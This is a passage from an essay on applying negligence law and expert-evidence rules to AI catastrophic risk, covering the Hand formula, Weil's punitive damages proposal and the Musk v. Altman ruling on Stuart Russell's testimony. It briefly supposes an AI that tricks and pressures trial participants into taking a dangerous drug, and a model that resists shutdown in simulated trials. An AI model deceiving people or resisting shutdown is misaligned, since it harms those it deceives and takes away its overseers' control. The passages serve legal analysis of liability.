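When a precaution reduces one danger but increases another, the formula should use the net change in risk. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady 2019) discusses *Cooley v. Public Service Co.*, a 1940 case in which a power line broke in a storm and touched a telephone wire. The resulting noise in a telephone subscriber's ear caused a trauma. The subscriber argued that the power company should have insulated its lines or hung wire baskets under them, and a jury found the company liable. New Hampshire's highest court rejected the verdict because both measures would have kept broken lines live, making them more likely to electrocute people in the street. The court said that a better precaution might have existed, but that the plaintiff had to identify and prove it.

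A precaution may also take benefits away from outsiders. In an example from Perry (2024), a bus driver could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 in expected harm. But the passengers are medical staff on their way to a hospital, and the delay would cost patients about $480 worth of care. This brings the total cost of slowing down to about $530, more than the benefit. Perry says that the traditional definition of negligence leaves out the patients' loss, so a driver who doesn't slow down is treated as careless. Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about negligence, preferring it to other kinds of AI liability partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity gives outsiders. *Cooley* shows that a court can count new dangers to outsiders, but it does not settle whether a court must also count benefits they would lose.

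The developer's own lost profits belong in B, the cost of the precaution. Pandya's railroad could electrify its tracks for $35,000, but it would lose $210,000 in profit from passengers who come to ride behind coal engines, so the total cost is $245,000. In the worked case, the $500 million includes any revenue the developer would lose by delaying its release.

Holding back a model that is good at finding software flaws keeps it from attackers and also from the people who would repair the flaws. Suppose keeping it from attackers lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, while keeping it from those who make repairs raises the probability by 1 in 12,500. The gross reduction is worth $1 billion, twice the precaution's $500 million cost. The net reduction is only 1 in 50,000, worth $200 million, so the precaution fails the cost-benefit test. Both estimates are uncertain, and a modest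 change in either could reverse the result.

### The rival who would release anyway

A developer may argue that its precaution would have made no difference because a competitor was about to release the same capability. Suppose two companies each have a model that would help an attacker carry out the same attack. The probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if either company releases its model without a $500 million precaution, and zero if both take the precaution. If both skip it, each can truthfully say that its own precaution would have achieved nothing. A court that accepts this argument from both would find neither negligent, although together they could have spent $1 billion to remove an expected loss of $10 billion.

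Feldman and Kim explain that the result depends on what the court assumes about the rival. If the court takes the rival's actual conduct as given, the defendant's precaution would not have reduced the risk, so there is no breach. If it assumes that the rival behaved efficiently and took the precaution, the defendant's precaution is worth $10 billion and omitting it was negligent. Brown's main results, and most of the economic theory that followed, assume that the other party behaves efficiently.

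Hand took a more realistic view of other people in *Carroll Towing* itself, where he thought the barge owner should have expected that someone might handle the mooring lines carelessly. If he had assumed that tug crews would be careful, a bargee would have had much less to guard against. Guttel quotes a leading treatise for the similar point that people must expect some negligence from others and take precautions against it. In these examples, though, other people's carelessness requires the defendant to take more precautions, while the developer with a reckless rival is asking to take fewer.

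Courts already reject a similar excuse when they decide causation. Normally the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Grady's 1983 article notes that courts relax this rule when two people each did enough to cause the harm alone, since otherwise each could escape liability by pointing to the other. It would be odd for courts to accept such an excuse when they decide breach.

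The argument also applies mainly to misuse, where an attacker who cannot get one company's model will use another's. If the danger is that the defendant's own model will act against its operators' wishes, a rival's release adds a second risk without removing the first. And if the rival is six months behind, the precaution would still have delayed the danger by six months.

A defendant's behavior may also affect what its rivals do. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by releasing something unsafe. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for the resulting harm. An estimate of how much one company's release raised the world's risk would include this effect, so it could still be too high for a court's purposes.

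A company might write the rival argument into its safety policy and promise to judge each release by its "marginal risk," the risk it adds to what other models already make possible. This compares releasing the model with holding it back, while the formula compares releasing it with and without a particular precaution. The two comparisons are the same only when the precaution in dispute is holding the model back. Suppose a release adds 1 in 50,000 to the probability of catastrophe, and a $50 million filter would remove nearly all of that. The company could call the added risk small, but omitting the filter would be negligent because it would prevent almost $200 million in expected losses. Following its own policy in good faith would not be a complete defense. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a haystack that caught fire, the court refused to excuse a defendant for having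 acted on his own best judgment.

### Weil's punitive damages proposal

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. They would owe punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and pressures people into taking a dangerous drug. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Dividing this equally gives each victim $20 million in punitive damages.

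When the injuries differ, the formula for one plaintiff's punitive award is

N × (plaintiff's harm ÷ total compensable harm) × (plaintiff's elasticity ÷ average elasticity)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large for the developer to pay for. Elasticity measures how much the precautions that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If halving the risk of the injury also halves the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If halving the risk of the injury cuts the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth, the elasticity is 0.2, and the plaintiff gets a smaller share.

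To estimate N, evaluators would list the pathways by which the system might cause a catastrophe. For each pathway, they would use tests to estimate the chance that the system could follow it and the chance that it would if it could. They would then multiply the two chances by the size of the loss and add up the results for all the pathways. The sum would be a minimum, because nobody can list every pathway. Very small probabilities would be hard to establish. Even after 300,000 independent trials without a failure, evaluators could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 in 100,000 under the test conditions.

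N is larger than the figure the Hand formula uses, because it covers all the uninsurable risk from the system. In the conversion above, N would be $5 billion, while the Hand formula would use the $100 million that the precaution would save. The two approaches still lead to the same decision, because a developer that expected to pay $5 billion for the risk would not spend $500 million on a precaution that reduced that amount by $100 million. The advantage of Weil's approach is that it gives the developer a reason to look for better precautions that no plaintiff has thought of.

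*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate constitutional due process. Weil accepts that current doctrine is a serious obstacle, because carelessness alone generally doesn't justify punitive damages and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, they would be 200 times the compensation. Weil replies that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone deters too little, and that state courts or legislatures could change the rules.

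Trout also expects courts' estimates to be improvised and to vary widely. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury at least knows how a particular system failed. Jurors could use that failure as evidence of what the developer should have known, but they would still have to judge what the risk was at deployment. In the AXRP interview, Weil adds that jurors' errors can be large as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

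That last answer does not cover awards larger than the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $5 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $0.5 billion or $9.5 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with only $5 billion would pay an average of $2.75 billion, so it will take too little care. Random errors are even worse for an ordinary finding of breach, where a small change in P can decide the whole case.

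A developer might also learn to prevent the small injuries that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil recognizes this danger and uses elasticity to address it, but this only partly works. The formula compares each injury's elasticity with the average, so it shifts money toward the injuries most closely tied to catastrophe without reducing the total. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.1, the developer would still owe all of N and could still avoid paying it by preventing every injury. In a separate comment, Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones.

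Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The warning applies strongly to Weil's proposal, because a company's own evaluations could help plaintiffs calculate the damages. Weil argues that developers who expect to pay for risks will look for ways to reduce them. This argument is more convincing if outsiders can also test the models, because a company could not then keep N low by declining to measure it.

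Trout would replace the punitive awards with a government fee on large training runs, based on a regular survey of experts. The experts would typically estimate how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power was to cause a given disaster within a given time. Their estimates would be closer to what a negligence court needs than a survey estimate of total risk over the century, but the court would still have to find out how much the missing precaution would have reduced the risk.

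## Whether a court will admit a probability of AI catastrophe

An expert's estimate of how much a precaution would have reduced the risk of catastrophe helps a plaintiff only if the judge lets the jury hear it. In federal court that depends mainly on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert opinions. In March 2026, in what was probably the first ruling of its kind, a federal judge in California barred a jury from hearing estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. But that lawsuit was about a charity's promises, and the expert was citing other people's estimates. A negligence case in which the expert had worked out their own estimate would raise different issues.

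### What Rule 702 requires

The Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, and the National Academies publish a manual to help judges with scientific evidence. According to a chapter in its latest edition, the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), the party offering an expert must answer any objection by showing that the witness is qualified and that the testimony probably meets four conditions:

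- The expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

"Probably" here means more likely than not, and it applies to the conditions, not to the expert's conclusion. So a judge can admit an expert's estimate that a risk is 1 in 100,000 without believing the estimate is right.

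A December 2023 amendment added this burden to the rule's text because many federal courts had been leaving juries to sort out weak data and carelessly applied methods. The amendment also reworded the last condition to stop experts from claiming more than their methods can support. In one earlier case, an expert testified to a phone's precise location when the technology could show only the general area. An AI expert who says "1 in 1,000" when the evidence supports only "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000" makes the same mistake.

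Showing that an expert is qualified is usually the easiest part of getting testimony admitted. One appeal court let an engineer with nearly three decades at Ford identify a kidnapper's car from surveillance video. In a case about AI risk, though, a developer could argue that a computer scientist knows how models fail but has no special skill in estimating probabilities. It could make the opposite objection to a superforecaster.

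The requirement of sufficient facts is harder to meet. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad* (2019), a man with mesothelioma attributed his illness to asbestos fibers on his father's work clothes. Two experts agreed with him, but neither knew how much asbestos the father had encountered at work. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore found that their opinions had too little basis. An AI expert who knows nothing about the defendant's model would be in a similar position if asked how much a safeguard would have reduced the model's risk.

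### Reliable methods

For most of the twentieth century, courts judged scientific evidence by a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about a lie detector. The judge asks whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. Some states, including California, Illinois and New York, still use versions of this test. It does not require specialists to agree on the method's results, so the wide spread of AI risk estimates would not by itself make an estimate inadmissible. The parties would more likely dispute which specialists belong to the relevant community. Forecasting researchers may accept expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and recording their reasons, while many computer scientists may not.

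The Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which made judges decide whether a method is reliable. The Court suggested five factors, none of them essential: whether the method is testable, whether it has been through peer review, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely scientists accept it.

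*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned a man who blamed his lung cancer on industrial chemicals (PCBs). His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court found an "analytical gap" between the studies and the experts' conclusion, because only the experts' say-so (*ipse dixit*) connected the two. The Court also held that appeal courts should overturn a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude expert testimony only for abuse of discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same AI expert's testimony, and appeal courts could uphold both.

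*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the reliability requirement to experts who rely on experience instead of science. The Court upheld the exclusion of testimony from a tire analyst who had invented a four-part test for whether a defect had caused a blowout, then discounted results that pointed the other way. It accepted that experience can be a proper basis for an opinion, such as that of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odors at a sniff. But experts must be as intellectually rigorous in court as in their ordinary work.

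### Other people's estimates

An expert on AI risk will probably want to cite surveys and the views of well-known researchers. These are hearsay if a party offers them to prove that they are true, because the people who made them are not in court to answer questions. Rule 703 allows an expert to rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on it. In one case, a court let a biomedical engineer use medical literature to form an opinion about a hip implant, because engineers in that field rely on it.

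Under Rule 703, when an expert relies on inadmissible material, the side that called the expert can disclose it to the jury only if its value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. An expert might therefore be allowed to use the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys in forming an estimate but not to quote the median to the jury.

Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even relevant and reliable evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. This test favors admitting evidence, unlike the test in Rule 703, which favors keeping out the hearsay underlying an expert's opinion.

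### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk provided most of OpenAI's early funding and sued in 2024, accusing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning its charitable mission in order to make money. Musk's lawyers planned to call Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, as a safety expert. OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude his testimony. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, March 25, 2026) deals with four opinions. The third refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people at almost everything.

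| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Admitted |
| Without more investment and progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Admitted |
| If the risks are not adequately addressed, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

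The judge found Russell qualified, citing nearly fifty years of work on AI. OpenAI objected that Russell had no opinion about its own safety practices, but the judge thought the general evidence could still help a jury decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments. OpenAI also said the third opinion rested on Russell's say-so and an anonymous news article. The judge accepted Russell's experience as a sufficient basis and noted that Russell had also cited the enormous private investment in AI.

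The judge rejected the fourth opinion for two reasons. First, Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt them. Quoting a Ninth Circuit decision in a criminal case, the judge said that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay." Second, the judge held under Rule 403 that the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed the opinion's value, to the extent that the opinion relied on unsupported assertions of those probabilities.

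The order does not discuss Rule 703. A later plaintiff could argue that the rule allows an expert to analyze published forecasts and use them to reach an independent conclusion. Russell had not done this, so the judge did not need to consider whether the rule allows it.

The order attributes the probabilities to other people, and it is the better authority on what Russell was offering to tell the jury. At the March 13 hearing, however, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had determined that there was a 1% to 3% risk of an existential catastrophe each year for ten years, according to Local News Matters. Musk's lawyers did not quantify the risk and said they were citing industry leaders' estimates only to show that it existed.

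The two accounts may be compatible. An annual risk of 1% comes to about 10% over ten years, and 3% to about 26%. Those totals resemble other people's estimates that Russell had discussed, so the lawyer may have been describing annual rates that Russell had calculated from them, though this is only a guess.

### What Russell said under oath

Russell's deposition, taken on December 2, 2025, is a problem for anyone who wants to present a probability of AI catastrophe to a jury. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that a lawyer asked whether there was any scientifically reliable way to estimate the percentage risk of extinction from AGI. Russell called this "the right question" but did not offer a method. When asked again, he said it was "very difficult partly because we don't understand how these systems work."

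Russell also said that the economist Daron Acemoglu had given a figure of 25%, but Russell did not know where it came from, only that it was Acemoglu's best guess. That answer would make it hard to argue under Rule 703 that experts reasonably rely on the figure. A different expert might know more about how a particular survey produced its numbers.

Russell was more definite about how much risk would be acceptable, suggesting a level closer to 1 in 100 million a year. He saw nothing in other experts' statements to suggest that the actual risk was anywhere near that low. A person can reasonably believe that a risk is above some level without being able to say exactly how large it is. But in a negligence case, the relevant level would be the break-even probability for a particular precaution, and the expert would need a basis for saying that the precaution would have reduced the risk by more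 than that.

### The trial

The lawyers disagreed about how far the March order went. On April 30, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that it barred only numerical estimates of extinction, so Russell could still refer to the risk in words. Piedmont Exedra reports that the judge rejected this argument and barred Russell from discussing a catastrophic or extinction event at all. This was consistent with the March order, which had excluded an opinion that contained no number, even though most of the order's reasoning was about numbers.

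The judge's main concern was that the trial would turn into an argument about AI safety. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, quotes the judge as saying that a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but "That is not this trial." Russell testified on May 4 about the pressure on companies and countries to reach AGI first. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* describes this testimony as explaining why slowing down can itself look risky to competitors.

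On May 18 the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026)). DW notes that the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports that the jurors never ruled on the accusations themselves and that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. An appeal about whether Musk sued in time could easily end without a ruling on Russell's evidence.

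A trial judge's order does not bind other judges, so this one would matter to a future negligence case mainly for its reasons, several of which would not apply there. The expert could offer a personal estimate and explain how they reached it. The size of the risk would be a central issue rather than a distraction, which would greatly increase the estimate's probative value under Rule 403.

In the same order, the judge also admitted a percentage from Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, who estimated that 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value was attributable to Musk. He based this on Musk's share of the early funding, an ownership stake proposed in 2017, Musk's stake in a later AI company, and Musk's nonfinancial contributions. OpenAI objected that this was not an accepted method and that Wazzan had picked convenient factors. The judge replied that the circumstances were new, that Wazzan had explained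 why each factor mattered, and that the complaint about convenient factors affected how much weight the jury should give the testimony, not whether the jury should hear it.

A plaintiff could argue that an estimate of AI risk deserves the same treatment if the expert identifies the factors and explains how they lead to the number. The comparison only partly helps, because Wazzan was dividing up the value of an existing company and could compare Musk's share with actual investments and ownership stakes, while nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes.

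### Testing and error rates

The lack of records is the strongest ground for excluding an estimate of total catastrophe probability. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), an appeals court admitted results from STRmix, a computer program that analyzes DNA mixed from several people. Researchers had tested the program on mixtures whose contributors they knew, and 99.1% of the time it correctly excluded people who had not contributed. More than 50 peer-reviewed articles discussed it. Researchers cannot test AI extinction forecasts in this way because they have no set of known extinctions to check them against.

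Experts could instead show how well they forecast other things, but the tournament's results make short-term accuracy weak evidence that someone can forecast a catastrophe. Federal courts also consider whether a field "is known to reach reliable results" for the kind of opinion an expert wants to give. A developer would have a good argument that forecasting AI catastrophes is not known to produce reliable results.

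*Daubert*'s factors are flexible, however, and courts sometimes excuse gaps that the subject makes unavoidable. In *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), the Ninth Circuit said that expert testimony can be reliable without peer review or publication, especially about diseases so rare that nobody is likely to publish studies of them. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about unprecedented AI accidents, but it is weaker because doctors who testify about a rare disease have at least seen patients with it or with related diseases.

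A court has more reason to admit an estimate of a particular safeguard's effect than an estimate of total risk, because evaluators can partly test the safeguard. Those tests have an error rate, and other evaluators can try to reproduce the results. A judge could reasonably admit the test results and exclude an expert's figure for total risk.

### The step from evidence to a number

Even good tests may not support the conclusion an expert draws from them. Suppose a model resists being shut down in 12 of 1,000 simulated trials. An expert who concluded from that result alone that the chance of catastrophe is 1.2% would leave an analytical gap as large as the one in *Joiner*. A catastrophe would also require that the model have an opportunity to resist outside the test, that it be able to cause mass death, and that its operators fail to stop it. The expert would have to estimate the probability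 of each and explain how the estimates depend on one another.

Expert elicitation can make the steps behind an estimate visible. The organizers would first define the catastrophe and the period precisely, then give several experts the same evidence and ask for a separate probability at each step. As in a Delphi study, the experts would exchange reasons and could revise their answers. The report would give a range and identify the assumptions that affected it most. This process would provide something like the standards and controls in *Daubert*, and the other side could cross-examine an expert about each step.

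A procedure of this kind cannot make the experts' estimates accurate if they are all guessing about the same step, so a challenge is most likely to succeed against those inputs. But the procedure would distinguish an expert from someone who simply announces a figure, and a judge who found the inputs adequate could leave the remaining doubts to the jury.

The timing of the work also matters. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert*, the Ninth Circuit reconsidered the case and gave more credit to research that experts had conducted independently of litigation. The large AI surveys have this advantage, but they cover total risk. An estimate for one defendant's missing precaution would almost certainly be made for the lawsuit. That should not count heavily against it because, as the National Academies point out, nobody can be expected to investigate the cause of a particular plaintiff's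 injury before the injury occurs.

Disagreement among experts is not enough reason to exclude any of them. In *Ruiz-Troche v. Pepsi Cola* (1998), a trial judge rejected a pharmacologist's estimate of how much cocaine a driver had taken, because other pharmacologists used a different technique. The appeals court reversed, saying that judges should not choose between competing theories if the experts reached them by sound methods. All five experts in the worked case could therefore testify. A judge may be suspicious of an expert whose conclusion no one else in the field would reach, but these estimates are so far apart that it is hard to say who the outlier is.

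### Subjective and Bayesian probabilities

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (2025), the statistics chapter of the same manual, explains that the frequency theory behind most courtroom statistics provides "no meaningful way" to assign a probability to a hypothesis. In that theory, probabilities describe how samples behave. A 95% confidence interval, for example, does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true value lies inside it. An expert who gives a probability that a particular AI system would cause a catastrophe is therefore usually stating a degree of belief rather than a statistical result.

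Bayesian statistics allows this. A Bayesian starts with a prior probability, which expresses a belief before seeing the evidence, and then updates it:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. In *Gissantaner*, STRmix produced a ratio of 49 million to 1 for the defendant's DNA. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be far less decisive, so suppose that some new finding has a ratio of 3 to 1. Two people with very different priors would end up here:

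| Evidence | Posterior if the prior is 1 in 10 | Posterior if the prior is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA result (49 million to 1) | More than 99.99% | 99.98% |
| AI finding (3 to 1) | 25% | 0.03% |

The DNA evidence makes the choice of prior almost irrelevant. With the AI finding, the two people's estimates start a thousandfold apart and are still more than 800-fold apart afterward, so the expert's final number depends mostly on what the expert believed before looking at the evidence.

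The second edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2000) said that courts had rarely used Bayesian analyses except in paternity cases, and that many statisticians worried about arbitrary priors. The 2025 edition is slightly more favorable. Schachtman Law's *A Bayesian Toehold in the New Reference Guide to Epidemiology* quotes its epidemiology chapter as saying that studies using Bayesian analysis "have begun to gain a toehold in litigation," though Schachtman Law considers this largely unsupported. Even if it is true, those studies apply Bayesian methods to data about sick and healthy people, so their growing acceptance would do little to support admitting a probability of AI catastrophe that rests almost entirely on a prior.

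The 2000 manual describes a way for experts to avoid choosing a prior for the jury. In a DNA case, the expert can present a table showing what the result would be for each of many priors. An AI expert could do the same with the total risk. With a 1% share for the defendant's system and a 2% reduction from the precaution, the table for the worked case would look like this:

| Total catastrophe probability | Marginal risk reduction | Expected loss avoided |
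|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 in 1 million | $10 million |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| 25% | 1 in 20,000 | $500 million |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |

The expert would need a reliable basis for only the 1% and the 2%, and would not have to defend a personal view of the total. That should make the testimony more likely to be admitted. But the jurors would then have to decide whether the total was above the 25% break-even point, and they would be even less able than the experts to justify an answer.

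### If the judge excludes the estimate

A judge who is undecided about reliability might still exclude a figure under Rule 403. OpenAI's lawyer warned at the March hearing that extinction estimates could make jurors afraid for themselves and their families. They could do the same in a negligence case. P also had an outsized influence in Jaeger's experiments, which is another reason for caution. But jurors are legally supposed to consider the probability of harm, so its influence on them is not automatically unfair. The danger of prejudice is also much smaller if a judge decides the case alone, as with an injunction.

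A plaintiff whose expert is excluded can lose the case without a trial, as happened in both *Daubert* and *Joiner* after judges excluded the plaintiffs' experts on causation. Without an admissible estimate, the plaintiff in the worked case could not show by calculation that the precaution's effect exceeded 1 in 20,000. The plaintiff might still reach a jury with testimony like Russell's second opinion, that AI presents substantial risks, because jurors given the usual instruction on reasonable care do not have to supply a number. A judge could also appoint a neutral expert, and the developer's own past statements about the risk may be admissible even when its opponents' estimates are not.

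Rule 702 also applies to the developer's witnesses. The first expert in the worked case says the precaution would have reduced the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 10 million, and that figure needs a reliable basis, just as the fifth expert's 1 in 100 does. Because the plaintiff has the burden of proof, the developer can often do without a figure of its own. If it offers one, or has a witness call the danger negligible, the plaintiff may get a second chance to introduce an estimate the judge had excluded. The *Musk* order let either side ask the judge to reconsider excluded evidence if the other side opened the door to it.

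## Court-appointed experts and science panels

If all five experts in the worked case testify, the jurors must choose between estimates they cannot check. Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion as a judge, complained about this problem in 1901. Courts hear experts because jurors lack the experts' knowledge, he argued, but then ask the same jurors which expert is right, although the answer depends on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own." Hand thought only people with specialized training could properly test such claims. He also pointed out that courts had older options, such as choosing jurors who knew the subject or asking skilled people to advise the court. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, calls Hand's problem the "expert dilemma."

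The problem gets worse when the parties pick the experts. A speaker in CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* describes scientific opinion as a bell curve, with each side's lawyers recruiting from opposite ends. Payment matters too. Saks cites a 2013 experiment in which researchers paid 108 experts to review the same case files and randomly assigned each to one side. Without any prompting, the experts' views tilted toward the side that had hired them. The most extreme witnesses in the worked case, whose estimates are 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100, may be there because lawyers sought them out.

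### Rule 706

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge appoint an expert witness who works for neither side. The process has six steps:

1. Either side or the judge proposes an appointment. The judge may ask both sides for names and can choose someone else, but the expert has to agree to serve.
2. The judge explains the expert's duties in writing, or at a conference both sides can attend.
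3. The expert tells both sides about any findings.
4. Either side may take the expert's deposition, which means questioning the expert under oath before trial.
5. The judge or either side may call the expert to testify, and both sides may cross-examine.
6. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge decides.

The parties can still call their own experts. The judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court chose this one.

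A judge can instead appoint a technical adviser, who helps the judge understand the evidence and normally does not testify. This is quicker, but the parties have less chance to challenge what the adviser says. A special master does part of the court's own work, such as reviewing financial records, and reports back. In an AI case, an adviser could help a judge decide which experts to admit, and a master could supervise tests of the defendant's model. If a jury will hear a neutral opinion about the risk, that opinion should come from a Rule 706 witness, whom both sides can cross-examine.

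### Why judges seldom appoint experts

The Federal Judicial Center surveyed all 537 active federal trial judges in 1988, and 431 replied. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993) reports that 86 of those who replied, or 20%, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706. Just over half of those 86 had done so only once. Yet 87% of the judges who answered a question about usefulness thought such experts could help in some cases.

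Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty described an appointment as an extraordinary step, and 39 cited respect for the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own evidence. Others said that it was difficult to pay the expert, or that they had realized too late that they needed one. The survey is old, but Sidak, who had served as a court's economist, still described the practice as rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013).

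The number of appointments may understate the rule's effect. The rule's drafters expected the possibility of a neutral expert to have a "sobering effect" on the parties' witnesses. About a third of the judges who had appointed one expert said they had used the threat of an appointment to encourage a settlement. One judge described being able to make this threat when the two sides' experts agreed on almost nothing.

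That kind of total disagreement was also a common reason for appointing an expert. The judges often described apparently competent experts who contradicted each other on nearly every issue, in a field the judge did not understand. The worked case fits that description well.

### The breast implant panels

The best-documented panels come from lawsuits claiming that silicone gel breast implants caused connective tissue diseases affecting the whole body. Judge Sam Pointer of Alabama handled the pretrial stage of about 27,000 federal cases, and in January 1996 he sent about 70 of them back to Oregon. There, in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare*, Judge Robert Jones faced 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts.

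According to *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001), Judge Jones wanted advice rather than more witnesses, so he appointed an immunologist, an epidemiologist and a rheumatologist as technical advisers, and added a biochemist after the hearing. Both sides' experts testified before him, one discipline at a time. He then asked the advisers in writing whether each expert's methods were sound and data reliable, and whether the data supported the expert's conclusion and concerned the disease at issue. He also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion if epidemiological studies, which look for patterns of disease across groups of people, were missing or inconclusive.

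Three of the advisers found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts, but the fourth, the epidemiologist, thought that the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used their field's accepted methods. Jones excluded their testimony anyway, on other grounds. He thought all four reports essentially concluded that the evidence linking implants to disease was unreliable. That may be a fair reading of the reports as a whole, but the epidemiologist's report did not clearly support it.

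Pointer used Rule 706 to set up a national panel for women who had opted out of a general settlement. Business Insurance's *Judge Convenes Medical Panel to Assess Breast Implant Claims* (1997) lists the panel's members as an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist, who spent three days that July hearing both sides' experts. They considered general causation, meaning whether implants can cause such diseases at all. Whether an implant had made a particular woman ill was a question for her own case.

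In December 1998 the panel reported that it had found no link, though it left open the possibility of later studies finding one (California Healthline's *Silicone Implants*). Lawyers then questioned the members on video. The videos became part of the record in each case that Pointer returned to its home court, so the panel's four scientists could influence trials all over the country.

| | Jones's advisers | Pointer's panel |
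|---|---|---|
| Task | Advise the judge on whether to admit experts | Provide testimony on general causation for many trials |
| Cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $1 million, plus over $1 million for lawyers to represent the experts |
| Who paid | The parties | Mostly the federal courts |

The national panel cost much less per case, roughly $75 against $1,100 in Oregon, but it was much harder to run. The lawyers questioned its members about their contacts with the companies and the plaintiffs, and one side asked Pointer to disqualify a member and discharge the whole panel.

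Hooper and colleagues recommend such panels only for extraordinary cases. They advise judges to define conflicts of interest precisely, because scientists and lawyers seem to define them differently. They also advise judges to have candidates certify in writing that they have no conflicts. They found that later independent reviews agreed with both panels' reports, which is good evidence that neutral experts can get the science right when there is enough research to review.

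### Having the experts question each other

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious arrangement, which became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a dispute would present their case and cross-examine one another. The judges would be scientists from neighboring fields with no stake in the outcome. They would rule only on the facts and leave policy to politicians. This division is close to Gilles's distinction between finding the facts and weighing them. A science court could probably decide whether a safeguard worked in a particular test. It would be worse at estimating the total risk of catastrophe, because the judges would have as few settled facts to rely on as the advocates.

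Australian courts developed a simpler method called concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing," which English courts also use. The parties' experts typically meet before the trial and write down where they agree and disagree. They then testify together, and the judge leads a discussion in which they can question one another.

In the worked case, the discussion might quickly show that the gap between the second and fourth experts comes from smaller disagreements about the total risk, the defendant's share of it, and the precaution's effect. It would be less likely to close the gap, since eight weeks of argument barely changed either group's views in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

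### The climate chapter

The courts could also publish neutral guidance on AI risk for every judge, instead of choosing experts case by case. A dispute over climate science suggests that such guidance may not last long if powerful people object to it.

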